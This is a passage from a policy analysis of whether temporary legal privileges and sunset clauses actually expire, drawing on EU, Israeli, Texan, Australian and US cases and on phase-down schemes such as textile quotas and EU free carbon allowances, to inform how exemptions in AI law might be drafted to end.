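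In December 2025 the Commission proposed a wider reform of the device rules that would replace the five-year limit on new certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies. The limit works like a sunset clause on permission to sell, so removing it would spare makers from reapplying but make it more important that the reviews take place.

### Exemptions that last until the Commission answers

The EU's 2011 directive on hazardous substances in electrical equipment (RoHS) restricts lead, mercury and several other substances. The Commission may exempt a particular use if there is no practical or reliable substitute, or if the substitute would do more harm. Exemptions last up to five years for most equipment and up to seven for medical devices and measuring instruments.

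A company that wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before the exemption expires. The Commission should normally decide at least six months before the expiry date. If the company applied on time, the exemption stays valid until the Commission decides, so the company can keep using the substance even if the decision is late. If the Commission refuses, the exemption continues for another 12 to 18 months.

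Exemptions for mercury in common fluorescent lamps were due to expire in July 2016. Lamp makers applied for renewal in time, but the Commission did not decide until December 2021. The exemptions for the main types ended in 2023, about seven years late. By then LED lamps were a cheap replacement. Another exemption, for lead in solder that has to withstand high temperatures, was due to expire in July 2021. The Commission renewed it in September 2025, after manufacturers had already had four extra years.

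Protecting a company that applied on time from a slow regulator is fair, but the company also benefits from the delay, so it has little reason to send a complete file or press for an answer. The EU's device rules avoid part of this problem by setting a final date. A device maker can keep selling while its notified body assesses the device, but only until the end of 2027 or 2028, even if the assessment is unfinished.

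### Which exemptions ended?

These cases are well known partly because the exemptions lasted so long. Economists have had less reason to study grandfather clauses that stopped mattering as the exempted products disappeared. Only the power plant studies estimate what would have happened without the exemption. For devices and chemicals, we mostly know how long it lasted.

Waiting for old products to disappear worked badly in the American cases because owners could rebuild a boiler piece by piece, a device's exemption could extend to its successors, and chemicals do not age.

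The exemptions for metal-on-metal hips and fluorescent lamps did end. In both cases a regulator ruled on one narrow type of product, and buyers could switch to hips made of other materials or to LED lamps. This fits the idea that regulators can more easily withdraw a privilege when competitors can supply the customers. But the alternatives existed years before the decisions, so they were not enough by themselves. Electricity companies could also have built cleaner plants, but the EPA could not simply end the exemption for old boilers, which lasted as long as the owner avoided major modifications.

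Deadlines for regulators also worked less well than deadlines for companies. The FDA missed its 1995 deadline for old devices by many years, and the Commission was more than five years late deciding on lamps. The exemptions continued in both cases, so the companies lost nothing from the delay. A European device maker that failed to apply by 26 May 2024 lost the right to supply its old model, even though the EU had just given its competitors up to four and a half more years.

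## How often do legislatures let temporary laws expire?

In the few places where somebody has counted, temporary laws expire more often than people tend to think. But most of the laws counted gave nobody a lasting advantage. Congress has extended all four of the American privileges that most resemble those proposed for AI companies, although some lapsed along the way.

### Israel's temporary laws

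The Israeli parliament, the Knesset, normally puts "temporary provision" in the title of a law that is meant to expire, so such laws are easy to count. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit (2019), in *שעתן היפה של הוראות־השעה*, reviewed every law passed between February 1949 and June 2018. The Knesset passed 23 temporary laws in the first decade, just under 4% of all laws passed, and 172 between 2009 and mid-2018, almost 13%. The true number is slightly higher because some laws with an end date lack the label.

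For a 2018 study, Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, examined 68 of the Knesset's temporary laws. In March 2016 only 15 were still in force, and five of those had lasted more than ten years. The Knesset had extended 30 of the 68 at least once, and 20 of those more than once. The laws lasted five years on average. In a summary of the study, *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) wrote that the findings challenge the common assumption that "the sun rarely sets on sunset legislation".

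Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit acknowledge that their sample may not be representative. Some of its laws were never likely to last. Ten dealt with a single event, such as the funding of one election, so there was no reason to renew them afterwards. A policy can also outlive the temporary law that created it. In 2001 the Knesset opened voluntary national service to men as an experiment. Three years later the government called the programme a success but wanted to keep it temporary, and a parliamentary committee asked how long an experiment could go on. In 2006 the Knesset replaced the temporary law with a permanent one. A count of temporary laws would normally include the first law as an expiry.

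It isn't always clear whether a temporary law is still in force. The Knesset's database listed 23 of the 68 laws as current and a commercial database listed 18, but Bar-Siman-Tov checked each law's latest end date and found 15 still in force.

The Israeli record gives little support to the argument that end dates help legislators learn. Fifty-nine of the 68 laws had no clause requiring evaluation, and only six of the 12 openly experimental laws had one. The Knesset could have gathered evidence anyway, but Bar-Siman-Tov said in *The political turmoil* (Kotler Hadari, 2020) that members sometimes receive the data on the morning of the debate. He also said that members find it easy to approve a law again because they have approved it once.

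End dates seem to help bills pass. Between 1988 and 2018 the Knesset passed 86.9% of the government's temporary bills, compared with 67.3% of all government bills. The temporary bills may have been less ambitious, but some members said openly that they would oppose a particular bill if it were permanent. Underhill and Ayres found that end dates did not generally raise support among the American public. Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit argue in a companion article, *The Legisprudential and Political Functions of Temporary Legislation* (2019), that legislators should not use an end date merely to overcome opposition.

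The longest-lasting law in the sample resembles the AI Act's exemption for legacy systems. In 1964 the Knesset passed a temporary law on registering public housing, which covered only buildings that the state had already built or begun. The Knesset has repeatedly moved the cut-off date to include newer buildings, and the law was still in force 54 years after it passed.

### Agencies under review in Texas

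Texas sets a date on which each state agency ends unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. The Sunset Commission typically reviews an agency once every 12 years. According to its *Impact of Sunset Reviews*, the commission has carried out 603 reviews since 1977. The state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7% of the number of reviews). It abolished another 54 (9%) but transferred their work to another body or merged it with that body's work.

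An agency's overall chance of being abolished is higher than 7%, because many agencies have been reviewed several times. If the 603 reviews covered about 200 agencies three times each, the state would have abolished about a fifth of them.

Even when a renewal bill fails, Texas usually keeps the service. In 2009 the bill for the transport department failed, and according to the state Comptroller the legislature needed a short special session to keep the department going. In 2025 the legislature declined to pass a renewal bill for the Lottery Commission, which reviewers had criticised as passive. The commission ended, but the legislature moved the lottery to the state's licensing department.

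Reviews have changed agencies more often than they have closed them. The legislature has adopted 80% of the commission's recommendations since 2001. In the two sessions before 2025, it also eliminated 68 types of licence, registration and permit, which more than 100,000 businesses and people had held. These figures come from the commission itself, but the number of abolished agencies is easy to check and does not especially favour the commission.

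### Australia's ten-year limit

A 2003 Australian act sets expiry dates for detailed rules that ministers and agencies make under powers that parliament has given them. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025), each rule expires on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of its registration, unless it is exempt or the government has deferred or realigned the date.

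The best figures come from the Attorney-General's Department's *Report on the Operation of the Sunsetting Provisions* (2017), as quoted by the lawyer Stephen Argument in *Is 'Sunsetting' Limping Off into the Sunset*. By 2017 the government had listed 2,024 instruments as due to expire. It let 413 lapse (20%), repealed 340 (17%) and replaced 462 (23%). The figures leave out the other 809, some of which may not yet have reached their expiry date.

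Some replacements repeated the old text. A maritime safety code of over 200 pages was due to expire on 1 April 2017. Just over a week before, the employment minister approved the same text for another two years so that a working group could finish its review. The Attorney-General's Department, which runs the scheme, deferred the expiry of its own directions on government legal work by a year. The act does not allow a second deferral, so the department remade the directions, although it expected to update them again soon.

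The count also leaves out rules that were exempted before their expiry date. In 2016 the government exempted all the Migration Regulations, which would otherwise have expired in October 2018. The minister said that remaking them would be expensive and create uncertainty for millions of visa holders, and that frequent amendments kept them up to date. Argument replies that if they were up to date, remaking them should not cost much. A Senate committee objected through most of 2017 but did not try to strike the exemption down. The government then exempted the Corporations Regulations and, in 2019, several sets of workplace rules. Since 2016 ministers have been able to grant most exemptions by regulation, without an act of parliament.

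An earlier mass repeal affects the count in the opposite direction. In 2012 parliament allowed the government to repeal spent and redundant rules in bulk, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Legislative Instruments Amendment (Sunsetting Measures) Bill 2012* (2012). In *Red Tape Cut for Business* (2012), the finance minister, Penny Wong, expected about 12,000 to be repealed. Many of them would otherwise have expired and raised the share of rules that lapsed. The rules in the 2017 count are therefore neither the most trivial nor the most important.

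| | What the count covers | Ended | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 68 temporary laws, checked in March 2016 | 53, some with permanent successors | 15 |
| Texas | 603 reviews of agencies and programmes since 1977 | 42 abolished; 54 more abolished with their work transferred or merged | The rest |
| Australia | 2,024 rules listed for expiry by 2017 | 413 lapsed, 340 repealed | 462 replaced; outcome of 809 not given |

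These counts are weak evidence of how often privileges end, because they mix privileges with burdens, public services and technical rules. The American reviews of antidumping duties, which had ended 43% of cases by 2008, are more relevant because those duties favour particular companies.

### Nuclear liability, from 1957 to 2065

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much a nuclear accident could cost the companies responsible. Electricity companies and their suppliers had been unwilling to build reactors without a limit, and insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. Congress promised another $500 million of public money for each accident and capped total liability at $560 million. The arrangement covered reactors licensed in the next ten years, by which time insurers were supposed to have enough experience to offer more.

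Congress has extended the act repeatedly since then, most recently in a March 2024 government funding law that extended it by forty years, to the end of 2065.

The act's expiry affected only new reactors, because licensed reactors keep their protection for life, so the end date put no pressure on existing owners, who benefited most. The act lapsed for new reactors in 1987 and again at the end of 2003, and Congress restored it in 1988 and 2005. The lapses drew little notice because no company was about to build a reactor.

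Congress changed the terms of the Price-Anderson Act as it extended the law. In 1975 it began to replace public money with payments that all reactor owners would have to make after a serious accident, and in 1988 it greatly increased those payments. Together with private insurance, they now provide about $16 billion. The industry's liability is still capped, but the industry has taken over most of the cost that taxpayers would originally have borne. These extensions are better evidence of learning than the two AGOA extensions of 2026, which changed only the expiry date.

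### Internet access taxes

In 1998 Congress barred states and cities for three years from introducing taxes on internet access. Like the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, this ban was meant to protect a young industry from fifty different sets of rules. Congress extended it in 2001, 2004 and 2007, then several times for short periods, and made it permanent in February 2016 in a law mainly about customs enforcement. By then the industry was no longer young, and supporters instead stressed what the taxes would cost households.

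The 1998 law also had a grandfather clause that let states already taxing internet access continue to do so. Congress kept extending this exemption along with the ban until 2016, when it set a final deadline of 30 June 2020. The exemption ended on that day, although the pandemic had left the states short of money.

Only about half a dozen states still had such taxes, and their members of Congress were heavily outnumbered. Internet companies wanted the exemption to end, and so did anyone who could promise voters a lower bill. These states had four years to adjust their budgets and would have needed a new act of Congress to get more time. Few privileges in AI law have such strong opponents.

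### Passengers on commercial spacecraft

Since December 2004, Congress has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from setting most safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft. The FAA may still protect people on the ground, and it may restrict a design or practice that has caused a serious injury or nearly caused one. Passengers fly at their own risk after the company has told them about the dangers. Congress called the ban a "learning period", in which companies would gain experience before the FAA wrote rules.

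The learning period was supposed to last eight years. Congress extended it in 2012 and again in 2015, a year after a pilot died in a test flight of Virgin Galactic's spacecraft. In 2023 and 2024 it granted several extensions of a few months each, then a longer one to 1 January 2028.

The first extension had a reasonable justification. No company had flown paying passengers to space under the law by 2012, so the FAA had almost nothing to learn from. Regular passenger flights began only in 2021. The original deadline was flawed because it was a fixed date, while the FAA's learning depended on flights. By 2024 the justification was much weaker, since companies had carried dozens of people.

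### Sharing information about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical details of attacks with each other or with the government. It was due to end on 30 September 2025. Both parties and industry broadly supported renewal, but Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee, wanted changes and blocked a quick extension. The act lapsed on the same night as the government's funding.

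Information that companies had shared before the lapse stayed protected, but anything they shared afterwards was not. Congress revived the act on 12 November 2025, in the law that reopened the government, but only until 30 January 2026. A second short extension took it to 30 September 2026. In June 2026 the House draft on AI proposed extending it to 2035. Companies have thus kept most of the protection, but they can no longer count on it lasting when they decide whether to build permanent systems for sharing data.

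### A ban that lapsed and tax cuts that mostly stayed

The 1994 assault weapons ban expired as scheduled on 13 September 2004. Six months earlier, the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to renew it for ten years by amending a bill that would have shielded gun makers from lawsuits. The bill's supporters then turned against it, and the bill failed 90 to 8. The House never voted on renewal. In 2005 Congress passed the liability shield without the ban and without an end date.

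Because the ban burdened gun makers, they only had to prevent a vote on renewing it. If it had been an exemption that benefited them, the same deadlock would have hurt them. A 2004 evaluation for the Justice Department found that the ban had so far had little measurable effect on gun violence, partly because it exempted weapons and magazines that people already owned. But there is no sign that this finding is why the ban expired.

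Congress put end dates on the tax cuts of 2001 and 2017 mainly because of a Senate rule. The rule lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority only if it does not increase the deficit beyond the period it covers, usually ten years. The sponsors wanted permanent cuts and accepted an end date to pass them. In 2010 Congress extended the 2001 cuts for two years, and in January 2013 it made them permanent for most people. The top rate returned from 35% to 39.6% for individuals earning over $400,000. In July 2025 Congress made most of the 2017 law's temporary cuts for individuals permanent, a few months before they were due to end.

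In 2013 nearly all taxpayers kept their lower rates, and the richest 1% or so lost theirs. Olson's explanation predicts the opposite, that small groups keep their privileges and large ones lose them. Voters apparently organise, or politicians fear that they will, when an expiry would reduce almost every pay packet. An exemption from an AI law would be much less visible to the public, so Olson's prediction probably applies better to it.

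| Law | First end date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability cap | 1967 | Extended to the end of 2065 |
| Ban on internet access taxes | 2001 | Permanent since 2016 |
| Exemption from that ban for states with older taxes | 2001 | Extended, then ended in June 2020 |
| Learning period for spacecraft | December 2012 | Extended to January 2028 |
| Protection for sharing cyber threats | September 2025 | Lapsed for six weeks, then short extensions |
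| Assault weapons ban | September 2004 | Ended |
| 2001 tax cuts | End of 2010 | Permanent for most people since 2013 |
| 2017 tax cuts for individuals | End of 2025 | Mostly permanent since 2025 |

Congress often attached these extensions to laws it had to pass anyway, such as those funding the government or the aviation system. Legislators who disliked a privilege would have had to vote against the whole package to stop its extension.

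### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Six of the eight measures in the table survived their first end date entirely or mostly intact, and a seventh lasted almost twenty years longer than planned. These examples don't show that most temporary privileges survive, because people write more about long-lasting measures, such as the nuclear liability cap, than about a tax break that quietly ended after three years.

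Long-lived laws would be over-represented even if nobody chose examples for their fame. Suppose a legislature grants ten exemptions every year, nine of which last one year and one of which lasts forty. After forty years, a list of the exemptions in force would contain 9 short ones and 40 long ones. More than four fifths of the list would be long-lived, although nine in ten of the exemptions granted lasted only a year. To avoid this error, a researcher has to follow every exemption granted in a given year, including those that have left no trace. Bar-Siman-Tov's sample comes closer to this than the American cases do, because it includes laws that nobody remembers.

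Some privileges deserve to be renewed, as the learning period for spacecraft arguably did when it was first extended. Two useful signs are whether the legislature had new evidence and whether it changed the terms. Congress changed the terms of the nuclear liability cap, and the industry now bears costs that the public once did. The ban on internet access taxes is harder to justify, because the original reason for it had largely gone by the time it became permanent. These signs are not conclusive, because a legislature may renew a good privilege unchanged or make small changes to a bad one so that it looks reformed.

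A lapse is just as hard to interpret. The protection for sharing cyber threats lapsed although most legislators wanted to keep it, and the WTO's ban on duties on downloads lapsed because members could not agree on how long to extend it. In 2003 Israel's Knesset passed a one-year law that stopped most Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza from gaining residency by marrying Israelis, and by June 2018 it had extended or amended the law 19 times. The law lapsed in July 2021 after a vote to extend it tied at 59 to 59, because opposition parties that supported the policy voted against the extension to embarrass a new government. The Knesset passed a new version eight months later, but a count taken in between would have recorded the law as having ended.

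## Does a gradual phase-down end more reliably than a single end date?

A phase-down shrinks a privilege before it ends, so its holders should have less to fight for when it does. There is little evidence that this makes the end date more likely to hold, partly because governments tend to leave the biggest cuts until last. Textile quotas ended on time after a ten-year phase-down, but the steps before the final one had freed little of the restricted trade. The EU began reducing its free carbon allowances in January 2026, and by July the Commission had proposed to slow the reduction.

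### The four shapes

If a privilege worth V₀ a year is phased out in equal annual steps over N years, it is worth V₀ × (1 − t/N) a year after t years.

If a privilege starts at value V₀ and has a fixed half-life of h years, its value after t years is V₀ × (½)^(t/h). This never reaches zero, so the drafter has to add a date or a minimum value at which the rest lapses.

Back-loaded steps are small at first and large later. One simple formula is V₀ × (1 − (t/N)²), though legislators usually list the percentages instead.

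A shared cap limits the total across all holders. If the cap in year t is C(t) and n(t) holders share it equally, each gets C(t)/n(t). A holder therefore keeps more when another leaves and less when a new one joins.

In the table, the privilege is initially worth 100 a year, the phase-downs last five years, and the half-life is one year. Under the shared cap, five holders start with 500 between them, the cap falls by 100 a year, and one holder leaves in year 2.

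| What remains after | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single end date | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Equal steps | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Fixed half-life | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Back-loaded steps | 96 | 84 | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Shared cap, each remaining holder | 80 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The same figures show what a holder would gain by postponing the rest of the schedule for a year, because that gain equals whatever is left (ignoring interest, and assuming nobody joins or leaves a shared cap). With equal steps, a year's delay before the first cut makes the holder 20 better off in each of the next five years, or 100 in total. With a single end date, the delay is also worth 100, all in year 5. So at the start, a delay is worth the same whatever the schedule's shape. After three years, it is worth 40 with equal steps, 64 with back-loaded steps, and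 still 100 with a single end date.

Withdrawing a privilege in steps doesn't always make it easier for the regulator to refuse a delay. In the extension game described earlier, the regulator gave in because withdrawal would have done the public 12 units of harm and another year's exemption only 5. If the regulator withdraws a fifth of the privilege at a time, both harms may also fall to a fifth, to 2.4 and 1, and it still gives in. Steps help when a small withdrawal does disproportionately little harm, such as when rivals can replace a fifth of the supply but not all of it.

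### Textile quotas that went on the last day

For decades, rich countries used quotas to limit textile and clothing imports from poorer ones. The main arrangement began in 1974, and governments renewed it several times. The WTO's Agreement on Textiles and Clothing replaced it on 1 January 1995 with a ten-year phase-down. The International Trade Administration's *WTO Agreement on Textiles and Clothing (ATC)* (2022) explains that importing countries had to move products to ordinary trade rules in stages and raise quotas on the remaining products faster than before.

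The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* set each stage as a share of a country's 1990 import volume. Each country had to move at least 16% on the first day, 17% at the start of 1998 and 18% at the start of 2002. That left 49% for 1 January 2005.

The list of products covered all textiles and clothing, including those that had never had a quota. According to the WTO, each of the first three stages had to include some yarns, fabrics, made-up goods such as bed linen, and clothing, but the importing country chose the products. Suppose a country imported 1,000 tonnes in 1990, 400 of them free of quotas. It could meet the first two stages (330 tonnes) without lifting any quota, and the third by counting the other 70 unrestricted tonnes and lifting quotas on 110 restricted ones. That would leave 490 of the 600 restricted tonnes under quota until the last day. The real figures differed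 by country, but *Agreement on textiles and clothing* found that this flexibility had let importers lift few restrictions in the first two stages.

The agreement made quotas grow faster by multiplying their old growth rates, which helped exporters whose quotas were already growing quickly more than others. It raised each rate by 16% in 1995, another 25% in 1998 and another 27% in 2002. A quota of 100 that had been growing by 6% a year reached about 234 by 2004, while one that had been growing by 1% reached about 116.

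In 2004, textile associations in the US, Turkey and other countries asked unsuccessfully for textile quotas to stay until the end of 2007. The WTO textile agreement ruled out any extension, and exporters who wanted the quotas gone could have blocked a change to that rule. The agreement and all its restrictions ended on 1 January 2005, as the WTO confirms.

China's exports of the newly freed products then rose so fast that the EU and the US negotiated new limits, using a special clause in China's WTO accession terms. The EU's limits covered ten product groups and ran to the end of 2007. The US limits ran to the end of 2008, when the clause expired. A schedule that lifted more quotas early would probably have spread the surge over more years, though China would still have gained a large share of the market.

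### Free carbon allowances

Companies in the EU's carbon market must hold one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The EU gives away many allowances so that factories don't move to countries with looser climate rules. For goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser, it is replacing this privilege with a levy on imports, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM). According to Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, the levy will rise from 2.5% of its full rate in 2026 to 100% in 2034, while free allowances shrink at the same pace.

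| Year | Free allowances left, current law | Free allowances left, July 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 2027 | 95% | 95% |
| 2028 | 90% | 91.5% |
| 2029 | 77.5% | 81% |
| 2030 | 51.5% | 59% |
| 2031 | 39% | 48% |
| 2032 | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| 2033 | 14% | 27% |
| 2034 to 2037 | 0% | 15% |
| 2038 | 0% | 0% |

The Commission had proposed cutting free allowances in equal steps, from 90% in 2026 to zero in 2035. In December 2022 Parliament and the Council settled on 2034 but made the early cuts very small. Parliament had wanted 2032, and EUROMETAL's *European Parliament agrees 2034 ETS free allocation deadline* reported the deal as a two-year delay. Although the phase-down ends a year earlier than the Commission proposed, it gives industry more free allowances in total. Leaving aside other changes to the formula, a steelworks entitled to a million free allowances a year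 before the cuts would have received 4.5 million over the whole phase-down under the Commission's plan, compared with 4.91 million under the law.

By 2026 the companies had lost only 2.5% of their free allowances, so they had almost as much to gain from a delay as before the phase-down began. In March ten governments, including Italy's, Hungary's and Poland's, called the carbon market an "existential risk" for key industries (Dwyer 2026, *Q&A*). Spain, the Netherlands and five other countries urged the Commission not to weaken it.

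The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) on 17 July. ICAP, an international forum on carbon markets, explains that from 2028 the proposal would give back 15% of the allowances that the phase-down takes away. Companies would still have 15% of their allowances after 2034 and would lose these only in 2038. The steelworks would receive about 5.97 million allowances in all, 1.06 million more than under current law. At €80 each, the extra allowances would be worth about €84 million.

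That is a large concession, but over four years it amounts to little more than one year of the steelworks' original entitlement. If the steelworks had kept its full entitlement until a single end date, a four-year extension would have given it 4 million extra allowances. The phase-down did not stop the Commission from proposing an extension, but it greatly reduced the number of extra allowances the extension would provide.

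From 2031 the Commission would also attach conditions to free allowances. A company would get 80% of its free allowances only after the authorities approved its plan to invest in cutting emissions in the EU. It would get the other 20% after proving it had invested an amount equal to the value of all its free allowances and cut emissions significantly. A company that moved production out of the EU would have to return allowances. The most efficient tenth of plants would be exempt from the investment conditions.

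Under another part of the proposal, goods that the EU adds to the levy later would start the phase-down from the beginning, rather than join the schedule at its current percentage. They would keep all their free allowances until the next five-year period and then start at 97.9%. On that wording, a product whose phase-down began in 2031 would keep some free allowances until the end of 2042.

Greg Van Elsen of Climate Action Network Europe told Dwyer that extending free allowances to 2038 "rewards delay instead of industrial decarbonisation". The Commission argues that companies could still move production abroad and that many sectors don't yet have a profitable way to cut emissions. Both views can be right, since the plants that have invested least may also be the most likely to move abroad.

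The number of free allowances also depends on benchmarks, not only on the percentages. In November 2026 Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to ease the benchmarks for some plants. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026) reports an increase of roughly 121 million allowances between 2026 and 2030. A few days later, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported a leaked compromise on the July proposal with further concessions on free allowances. Delépine of the news service Agence Europe writes that the Commission hopes for a final decision in the first quarter of 2027, and until then the schedule that ends in 2034 remains the law.

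### A pesticide exemption that holders had to renew every year

Farmers killed soil pests with methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the layer, developed countries had to cut their use from 1991 levels by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001, 70% in 2003 and 100% in 2005. The treaty allowed exemptions from the final ban for "critical uses". Governments had to apply for specific uses and amounts for each year, and show that growers had no technically and economically feasible alternative and were looking for one. A technical committee examined the applications before the treaty's members decided on them.

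The US had the largest exemptions.

| Year | Approved US critical uses, tonnes | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,550 | 37% |
| 2006 | 8,080 | 32% |
| 2007 | 6,750 | 26% |
| 2008 | 5,360 | 21% |
| 2009 | 4,260 | 17% |
| 2010 | 3,230 | 13% |
| 2011 | 2,060 | 8% |
| 2012 | 1,020 | 4% |
| 2013 | 560 | 2% |
| 2014 | 440 | 2% |
| 2015 | 380 | 1% |
| 2016 | 230 | 1% |

The phase-down had formally reached zero by 2005, but that year's exemption allowed American strawberry and tomato growers more of the pesticide than the 30% the US had been entitled to in 2004. The US had to take the excess from existing stocks.

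The exemption then halved about every two years on average, slowly at first and faster after 2009. That pace came from annual applications, in which growers had to show that the alternatives still did not work, rather than from a schedule set in advance. By 2017, twelve years after the ban, the US had no critical uses left. Small exemptions lasted longer elsewhere, and Australia still had nearly 30 tonnes a year for strawberry plants around 2020.

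A second exemption for the same chemical had no end date or cap and required no annual application. It covers quarantine treatment, such as fumigating timber or fruit before export, which still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year worldwide. The contrast favours annual applications, but it isn't a clean test because importing countries often require the fumigation, and exporters can't switch to another treatment until those countries accept it.

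### Noisy jets

In 1990 the US Congress banned large "Stage 2" jets, the noisier of the two main types then in service, from airports in the 48 contiguous states after 31 December 1999. The Federal Aviation Administration added interim targets for the end of 1994, 1996 and 1998. To meet them, an airline could either cut its Stage 2 fleet by 25%, 50% and then 75%, or have quieter Stage 3 jets make up 55%, 65% and then 75% of its fleet.

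The fleet-share option was weaker for a growing airline. An airline with 100 jets of each type could meet the 1994 target by buying 23 quieter jets and keeping all the noisy ones. It could still keep them in 1998 if it had bought a total of 200 quieter jets by then. All 100 noisy jets would still have had to stop operating at the end of 1999.

Congress allowed a delay only for airlines that had nearly finished the transition. An airline whose fleet was at least 85% Stage 3 by July 1999 could apply to keep its remaining noisy jets until the end of 2003 at the latest.

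The ban took effect on schedule, and GAO reported in 2001 that the change to quieter aircraft had gone as planned. Airlines could comply cheaply by fitting many old jets with "hush kits" that muffled the engines, instead of replacing the aircraft. In 2014, Delta was still flying DC-9s from the 1970s. In return, the same law also made it much harder for individual airports to impose their own noise limits, which airlines had feared would leave them with a different rule in every city.

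### Safeguard duties

A government may impose a safeguard, a temporary tariff or quota, when a surge in imports seriously injures a domestic industry. Under the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, a safeguard may last up to four years and be extended to eight in total, or ten in a developing country, whereas antidumping duties can continue for as long as reviews support them. If a safeguard lasts more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals. After a safeguard ends, the government must normally wait as long as it lasted before imposing another on the same product.

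The agreement does not say how much the government must loosen the safeguard each time. In February 2018 the US put a 30% tariff on imported solar panels, which was to fall by five points a year to 15%. In October 2020 President Trump raised the final year's rate to 18%. In 2022 President Biden extended the tariff for four years, at 14.75%, 14.5%, 14.25% and 14%. These cuts met the duty to loosen the tariff but saved importers almost nothing. The tariff reached the eight-year limit in February 2026, with its rate still nearly half the original.

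The EU's steel safeguard began in July 2018 with a 25% duty on imports above a quota. The EU enlarged the quotas slightly each year, but in April 2025 it cut their growth from 1% a year to 0.1%. The safeguard reached its time limit on 30 June 2026, and the EU replaced it with a stricter scheme. The Commission's October 2025 proposal for that scheme cut the quotas by almost half and doubled the duty to 50%. EUROMETAL's *Proposed CBAM factor relaxation maintains import risk* (2026) notes that others have challenged the new quotas as contrary to WTO rules.

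In both cases the maximum length did more to end the safeguard than the duty to loosen it, but it did not prevent a replacement under another name. Two prominent cases can't show how governments usually behave. But governments have to notify the WTO of their safeguards, so a researcher could count how many were loosened substantially before they ended.

### Do the steps make the end date firmer?

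None of these privileges can be compared with one that had the same holders and renewal rule but no interim steps. The jets offer the closest comparison. Congress left jets of 75,000 pounds or less, mostly business aircraft, out of the 1990 ban. In 2012 it banned the noisy ones from the end of 2015, with no interim targets, and that date held too. Owners had nearly four years' notice and could fit hush kits or sell the aircraft abroad. A single end date was enough for this smaller group, but it might not have been for the airlines in 1999, which had far more aircraft to replace.

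Governments repeatedly renewed the old textile quota arrangement, which had end dates but no steps towards removing the quotas. Its successor had such steps, and governments let it end on schedule. But the successor also ruled out extensions, and exporters had won it in a wider bargain in which they accepted, among other things, stricter patent rules. Since the steps removed so few quotas before 2005, the ban on extensions is the more likely explanation for why the successor ended on time.

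The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a phase-down limits the damage if the end date moves. The EU's July proposal would cost much less than four more years of full free allowances, and it would cost even less if the cuts had started earlier. If the EU had kept to equal steps, companies would have had only 80% of their allowances left in 2027, so a delay would have been worth less to them. A schedule that starts with a 2.5% cut loses most of this advantage.

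A phase-down also needs a quantity that can be reduced in steps. Tonnes of pesticide, numbers of jets and tariff percentages can easily be cut this way. An exemption from a conformity assessment can't, because a company has either assessed its hiring system or it hasn't. A phase-down of such a privilege would have to reduce something else, such as the number of new customers who may buy the exempt version each year.

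## How can an AI privilege be written so that it ends?

No wording can stop a later legislature from extending a privilege, but a drafter can decide who has to act to keep it, what they have to show, and how much it will be worth on its last day. In AI law, the drafter also has to define when an updated product counts as the same product, because software changes far more often than a power plant or a hip implant.

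### The cut-off date

The AI Act ties its cut-off for high-risk systems to the day the high-risk rules begin, so more systems became exempt when the legislature postponed the rules in 2026. A fixed calendar date avoids this. Legislators can still move it, as Israel's parliament has repeatedly done in its public housing law, but only through an amendment that opponents can see and contest.

A cut-off date before the rules start burdens companies that launch a product between the two dates, since they may have to comply before the standards are ready. A drafter can give such products a short transition period instead of an exemption. The strictest cut-off is the day the legislature adopted the rules, but that is hard on companies if, as in the EU, guidance on how to comply comes years later.

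### What happens if nobody acts

A privilege can end by default, continue by default, or continue until a regulator decides. Ending by default seems to work well when nobody resists it. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of laws against misinformation, found few sunset clauses outside COVID-19 measures. The COVID-19 measures, many of which had fixed expiry dates, make up a substantial share of the 34 instruments that governments have repealed or withdrawn. But they were emergency rules, not privileges, and presumably few people fought to keep them once the pandemic was over.

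Letting a privilege continue past its end date until the regulator decides protects companies from slow officials, but such a rule kept mercury lamps exempt for about seven extra years. A drafter can cap the extension, for instance at six months, even if the regulator has not decided by then.

Expiry by default can also end a privilege worth keeping, because a legislature may miss the date for unrelated reasons. The US protection for sharing information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks, although most of Congress wanted to keep it. The risk is smaller if the evaluation is due a full year before the end date.

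### Who may extend it, and how often

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how long AI protections last, describes protections that rest on administrative decisions as quick to create but revocable, and statutory ones as slower to create but durable. Privileges follow a similar pattern, as the US exemption for chip plants in China showed. If a statutory privilege has an end date, its holders need new legislation to extend it, which is slow to pass.

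EU legislators could let the Commission extend a privilege through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts itself. Under Article 97, these acts take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months, so an extension would go through if both did nothing. If the legislators kept the decision themselves, the privilege would end unless both institutions approved an extension. Legislation is slower, though. The 2026 amendments took eight months from proposal to law.

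Requiring a special majority for extensions works mainly for boards and agencies. The EU treaties fix the majorities for passing laws, so the AI Act cannot raise them, and the US Congress cannot bind a later Congress. A legislature can also amend a limit on the number of extensions, but including one does no harm, and the legislature would have to break its own rule openly to exceed it.

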